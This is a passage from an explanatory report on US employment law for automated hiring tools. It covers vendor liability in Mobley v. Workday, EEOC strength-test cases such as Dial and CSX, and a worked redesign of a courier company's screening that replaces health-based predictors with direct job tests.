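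Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review rules, so applicants can't sue over a missing notice. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general will generally have to give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action. Companies that violate the act knowingly or repeatedly don't get this grace period. An applicant can still sue for discrimination under Colorado's existing law, and the information from the notice could help her do so.

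### Employer or vendor

Under the ADA, the employer is usually responsible for a discriminatory test even if a vendor designed and ran it. Judge Gilbert took a similar view in *Amsted Rail* when the company blamed its medical contractor. Connecticut's law, like Colorado's, now states that using an automated system is no defence to a discrimination claim.

Colorado also makes vendors liable under its discrimination laws and divides the fault between vendor and employer. Neither company can use a contract to shift the whole cost of its own discrimination to the other. But a vendor isn't liable if the employer used its product in a way the vendor neither intended nor advertised. Nath and colleagues, for example, first designed their absence model for applicants and later proposed it for planning the workloads of current staff. If a vendor sold the later version for that purpose only and an employer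 used it to reject applicants, the employer alone would probably be liable.

The main federal case on vendors is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday instead of the employers, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, applicants could challenge software used by many employers in a single lawsuit.

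In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed people to join Mobley's age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, she refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The claims against Workday include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*, 2026). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws don't apply to the case. The judge called this argument "odd" because it would seem to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

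On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday argues that a court would therefore have to consider job by job whether it acted as an agent. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

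Workday also points out that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applications fail anyway. Suppose employers without the feature interview 3% of applicants and employers with it interview 2%. The feature would cut an applicant's chance of an interview by a third, but 97% of applicants would be rejected or hear nothing without it, and 98% with it. Workday's stronger point is that the applicants' expert did not analyse age. The data obtained from the company didn't include it.

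The disability class may be the hardest to certify. A deaf applicant and one with a bad back might lose points for different reasons, or only one might lose points, so a finding about one wouldn't decide the other's claim.

Another case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, does not require a comparison between groups. According to Mills, the plaintiffs sued in California in January 2026, alleging that Eightfold profiles and scores applicants without adequate disclosure. The case raises questions under consumer-reporting law. If a court decided that such scores are consumer reports, the federal limits on medical information in those reports could apply to them.

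In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint in Colorado against the software company Intuit and its vendor HireVue. A deaf Intuit employee did not get a promotion after a video interview on HireVue's platform. HireVue denied that Intuit had used an AI assessment. The dispute is mainly about whether the interview was accessible, so it tests the duty to accommodate more than the limits on predicting health.

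None of these three disputes depends on BMI or diagnosis data. The closest court decisions are those about BNSF, which applied a fixed BMI limit to people who already had conditional offers, and *Amsted Rail*, in which a contractor relied on a nerve test. Neither company used a trained model, so the courts didn't have to decide who is responsible when a vendor's software selects the predictors and an employer sets the cut-off.

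## How can an employer check attendance and physical ability without health data?

Instead of using diagnoses and body measurements, an employer can usually check attendance and physical ability more directly by asking applicants whether they can work the schedule and having them do part of the job.

### Matching each aim to a check

Under US rules, an employer could make these checks before an offer:

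| What the employer needs | Direct check | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on every shift | State the schedule and ask whether the applicant can work it | Asking about sick days |
| Parcels lifted and carried | Have applicants carry a parcel as heavy as those in the job | Asking about back trouble, or taking a pulse |
| Labels read correctly | Have applicants read some labels | An eye chart, which is a medical examination |
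| Fewer injuries | None is reliable, so change the job first | Forecasting injury from weight or a diagnosis |

The EEOC lets an employer ask whether applicants can do the job "with or without reasonable accommodation". But the application form cannot have separate boxes for "with" and "without", because the answer would show who is likely to have a disability.

The schedule question is weak because nearly everyone who wants the job will say yes to it. It still lets someone who can't start at 6:30 a.m. withdraw or ask about another shift.

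An employer can test lifting with the thirty-pound box test described earlier, as long as it doesn't measure applicants' blood pressure or heart rate. A wristband that recorded their pulse as they walked would probably turn the test into a medical examination.

An employer worried that an applicant might get hurt during the test can describe the test and ask for a note from the applicant's doctor. The note may say only whether the applicant can take the test safely.

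Employers should generally ask everyone applying for the same kind of job to do the demonstration. If an applicant needs an accommodation for it, the employer must either provide one that doesn't cause undue hardship or let her describe how she would do the task.

### How well job tests predict performance and injury

A work sample is a test in which applicants do part of the job. Its validity is the correlation between test scores and overall job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sackett and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, lowered the estimated validity of work samples by 0.21, from 0.54 to 0.33 according to Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*. The revised figure for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, is 0.42.

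Squaring these correlations shows that work samples account for about 11% of the variation in performance and structured interviews for about 18%, so neither method can reliably pick out the best workers. But a lifting test only has to show whether someone can move the parcels, which is much easier to judge than how good a courier they will be.

The evidence that physical tests prevent injuries is poor. *Health examination of people before they start work at a new job*, a Cochrane review of eleven studies, found that examinations focused on a particular job had inconsistent effects on muscle and joint injuries. In six of seven studies, examinations led to more rejections. In two other studies, applicants who had health problems and received recommendations for dealing with them had about as many injuries as applicants who had passed as fit. Cochrane rates all this evidence as very low in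 quality, but it gives some support to changing the work or training the person instead of rejecting them.

*An Evidence-Based Multidisciplinary Practice Guideline to Reduce the Workload due to Lifting* compares two studies of physical capacity tests for jobs with frequent lifting. In one, workers who had taken the test were less likely to report low back pain about seven months later. In the other, the test had no effect over ten and a half years, although the rejection rate doubled. The guideline recommends against using such examinations to prevent back pain. *The evolving role of physiotherapists in pre-employment screening for workplace injury prevention* (Legge, 2013) notes that physical capacity tests were becoming more popular despite limited evidence that they are valid for healthy workers.

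### Strength tests in court

Strength tests can exclude far more women than men. This table shows impact ratios calculated from the pass rates in three cases the EEOC brought under Title VII.

| Employer and job | Test | Men who passed | Women who passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial, sausage packing | Lifting a 35-pound bar for seven minutes | 97% | 38% | 0.39 |
| CSX, "heavy" railway jobs | Muscle strength on a machine | 87% | 30% | 0.34 |
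| CSX, "medium-heavy" railway jobs | Muscle strength on a machine | 94% | 47% | 0.50 |
| Stan Koch, truck driving | Joint movement and force | 93.9% | 52% | 0.55 |

Dial's test looked very much like the job. At its plant in Iowa, workers carried about 35 pounds of sausage at a time and loaded it at heights of 30 to 60 inches. The test's bar weighed the same, and its frames stood at about the same heights. But according to Judge Murphy's opinion in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Dial Corporation* (2006), workers averaged 1.25 lifts a minute and rested in between, while applicants averaged 6, usually without a break. Dial had told applicants to work at their own pace, but people competing for a job tend to go as fast as they can.

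After Dial introduced the test in 2000, women fell from 46% of new recruits to 15%. The company replied that injuries had also fallen, but that decline began in 1998, after Dial had started rotating jobs and lowering machines. Women also had a lower injury rate than men in two of the three years before the test. The Eighth Circuit upheld the finding that the test had an unlawful disparate impact. It also upheld a jury's verdict of intentional discrimination, because Dial had kept using the test despite knowing its effect. The EEOC (2006) put the women's award at about $3.3 million.

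The CSX pass rates come from the EEOC's complaint, as reported in SHRM's *EEOC: Strength Tests Risk Bias Against Women* (2017). According to the EEOC (2018), the railway denied the claims but agreed to pay $3.2 million and stop the testing. No court decided whether the tests were lawful. Judge Chambers's consent decree in *EEOC v. CSX Transportation, Inc.* (2018) required CSX to commission expert studies before introducing any new general strength or endurance test, but not before testing actual job tasks under conditions like those at work.

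The trucking company Stan Koch used a vendor's machine that measured movement and force in the shoulders, knees and trunk and combined them into one score. In 2021 a court ruled against the company, which had offered no expert evidence. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2022) reports that the EEOC's expert had found nothing that properly linked the score to a driver's tasks. The lawyers Maatman and Karasik (2021) report that, in a case about another trucking company's use of the test, the EEOC argued that the employer couldn't explain the scoring and had kept drivers who failed.

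Training applicants for a strength test would only partly solve the problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Sex Differences in Physical Ability* found that training narrowed the gap between men and women in muscular strength only modestly, and widened it in endurance. Flexibility tests may help more. The University of Iowa's *UI research suggests flexibility tests are often as good as strength tests* describes them as less discriminatory. An employer can also avoid testing for more strength than the job needs. A consultant quoted by SHRM said that asking applicants to lift 75 pounds for a job that requires 30 would not comply with the federal guidelines on selection.

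### Redesigning a courier company's screen

Suppose a US courier company scores applicants with a model that uses diagnosis, BMI, weight, height and commuting distance to predict absence. Its couriers start at 6:30 a.m., drive a van and carry parcels of up to thirty pounds. For each predictor, the company works out what it wanted to learn and whether it could learn that directly.

| Predictor | Decision | Reason |
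|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Replace with a parcel test and a question about the schedule | The company may not ask for it before an offer, and it doesn't show what someone can do |
| BMI | Drop | It predicts absence weakly and has no other use in this job |
| Weight | Drop, unless some equipment has a load limit | The company would have to justify the limit, and might be able to buy stronger equipment |
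| Height | Replace with a check that applicants can reach the van's controls and shelves | An adjustable seat or a step may solve any problem |
| Commuting distance | Keep only if the company can justify it | It isn't health data, but it may be a proxy for illness or race |

To decide whether to use commuting distance to predict absence, the company uses its records on 600 couriers. It fits a rule based on distance to 400 of them and tests it on the other 200, of whom 40 (20%) were often absent. The rule flags 50 people in the test group, of whom 11 (22%) were often absent. A random 50 would have included about 10, so the company drops distance and asks all applicants whether they can reliably reach the depot by 6:30.

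The parcel test also needs checking. In the first version, applicants have five minutes to carry five parcels from a van to a door. The company tries it on 80 couriers who all do the job well and had no part in designing it. It then tries a fifteen-minute limit, because couriers on a real route deliver a parcel about every three minutes. The results are invented.

| Time limit | Men who pass (of 50) | Women who pass (of 30) | Impact ratio | Good couriers who fail |
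|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 45 (90%) | 18 (60%) | 0.67 | 17 of 80 |
| 15 minutes | 49 (98%) | 28 (93%) | 0.95 | 3 of 80 |

The five-minute limit repeats Dial's mistake of testing at a faster pace than the job requires. The company adopts the fifteen-minute limit.

Everyone in this trial already does the job well, so it can show only how often good couriers fail the test, not whether the test identifies people who would struggle with the job. To find that out, the company could test everyone it recruits over several months, hire them whatever their results, and see how they cope, though this would be slow and some of them might struggle.

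Before the test, the company tells applicants what it involves and how to request an accommodation. The applicant's task is to get the parcels to the door, so someone who would use a hand truck on the route can use one in the test. The EEOC's 2022 advice on hiring software, since withdrawn, gave the similar example of a cashier in a wheelchair who may be entitled to a lower cash register. Software that rejects anyone who can't stand for long would exclude that cashier unnecessarily.

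A manager with the authority to overrule the result reviews every failed test. If an applicant explains that a medical condition slowed her down, the manager can offer a retest or another way to show she can do the work.

The company also records why it dropped, replaced or kept each predictor, along with the test results, the pass rates for men and women, and the reason for each rejection. It keeps medical documents from accommodation requests in a separate file. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Consent Decree* (2021), which settled the Stan Koch case for $500,000, is a useful model for these records. Before Koch could use a new physical test, an expert had to study its effect on women, the reasons for its pass mark and any less harmful alternatives, and write a formal report. The decree covers only sex discrimination, so a company that copied it would have to add checks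 for disability discrimination.

Even this redesigned screen will make mistakes. If the test fails 3 in 80 capable people, it will reject about 38 of every 1,000 capable applicants unless the review reverses those results. Someone whose condition varies may fail on a bad day, or pass on a good day and then struggle with a full shift. Other parts of the hiring process may also still use proxies for health, for instance if a recruiter marks down applicants with gaps between jobs.

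### Whether to predict absence at all

The redesigned screen no longer forecasts absence, which some employers would see as a serious loss. Absence costs money and leaves colleagues with extra work, and the schedule question will miss many applicants who will often be absent. Recruiters may also guess at reliability from a résumé, whereas a model trained on total absences would at least apply one rule to everyone. The company could test that rule on past workers, which it can't easily do with a recruiter's hunch.

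The best predictors of attendance, such as past sick leave and self-rated health, are mostly ones a US employer can't ask about before making a job offer. A forecast without them will probably be weak, and most of the people it rejects may well be good attenders. Even full medical information may not help much. In the only trial in the Cochrane review that examined sick leave in light work, a general health examination before employment did not reduce sick leave.

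An employer can also plan for absence instead of trying to hire people who won't have any. Suppose a depot needs 60 couriers a day, and each courier misses an average of 8 of 240 working days. On a typical day,

60 × 8 ÷ 240 = 2

couriers are away, so the depot needs about two spare couriers. If a screen cut the average absence to 7.5 days, 1.9 couriers would be away, and the depot would still need two spares.

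A firm with three couriers has a better reason to want a forecast, because it loses a third of its workforce when one is away. But it has too few workers to build or check its own model, so it would have to trust a vendor's model trained on other companies' staff.

Forecasting absence is easier to defend for employees than for applicants, because wrongly flagging an employee does little harm. *Advantages and disadvantages of an objective selection process for early intervention* describes a trial in which researchers screened employees for their risk of sickness absence and invited some of those at risk to preventive coaching. A mistake in hiring does more harm, and the lawful predictors are weak, so most employers have good reason not to forecast applicants' absence.
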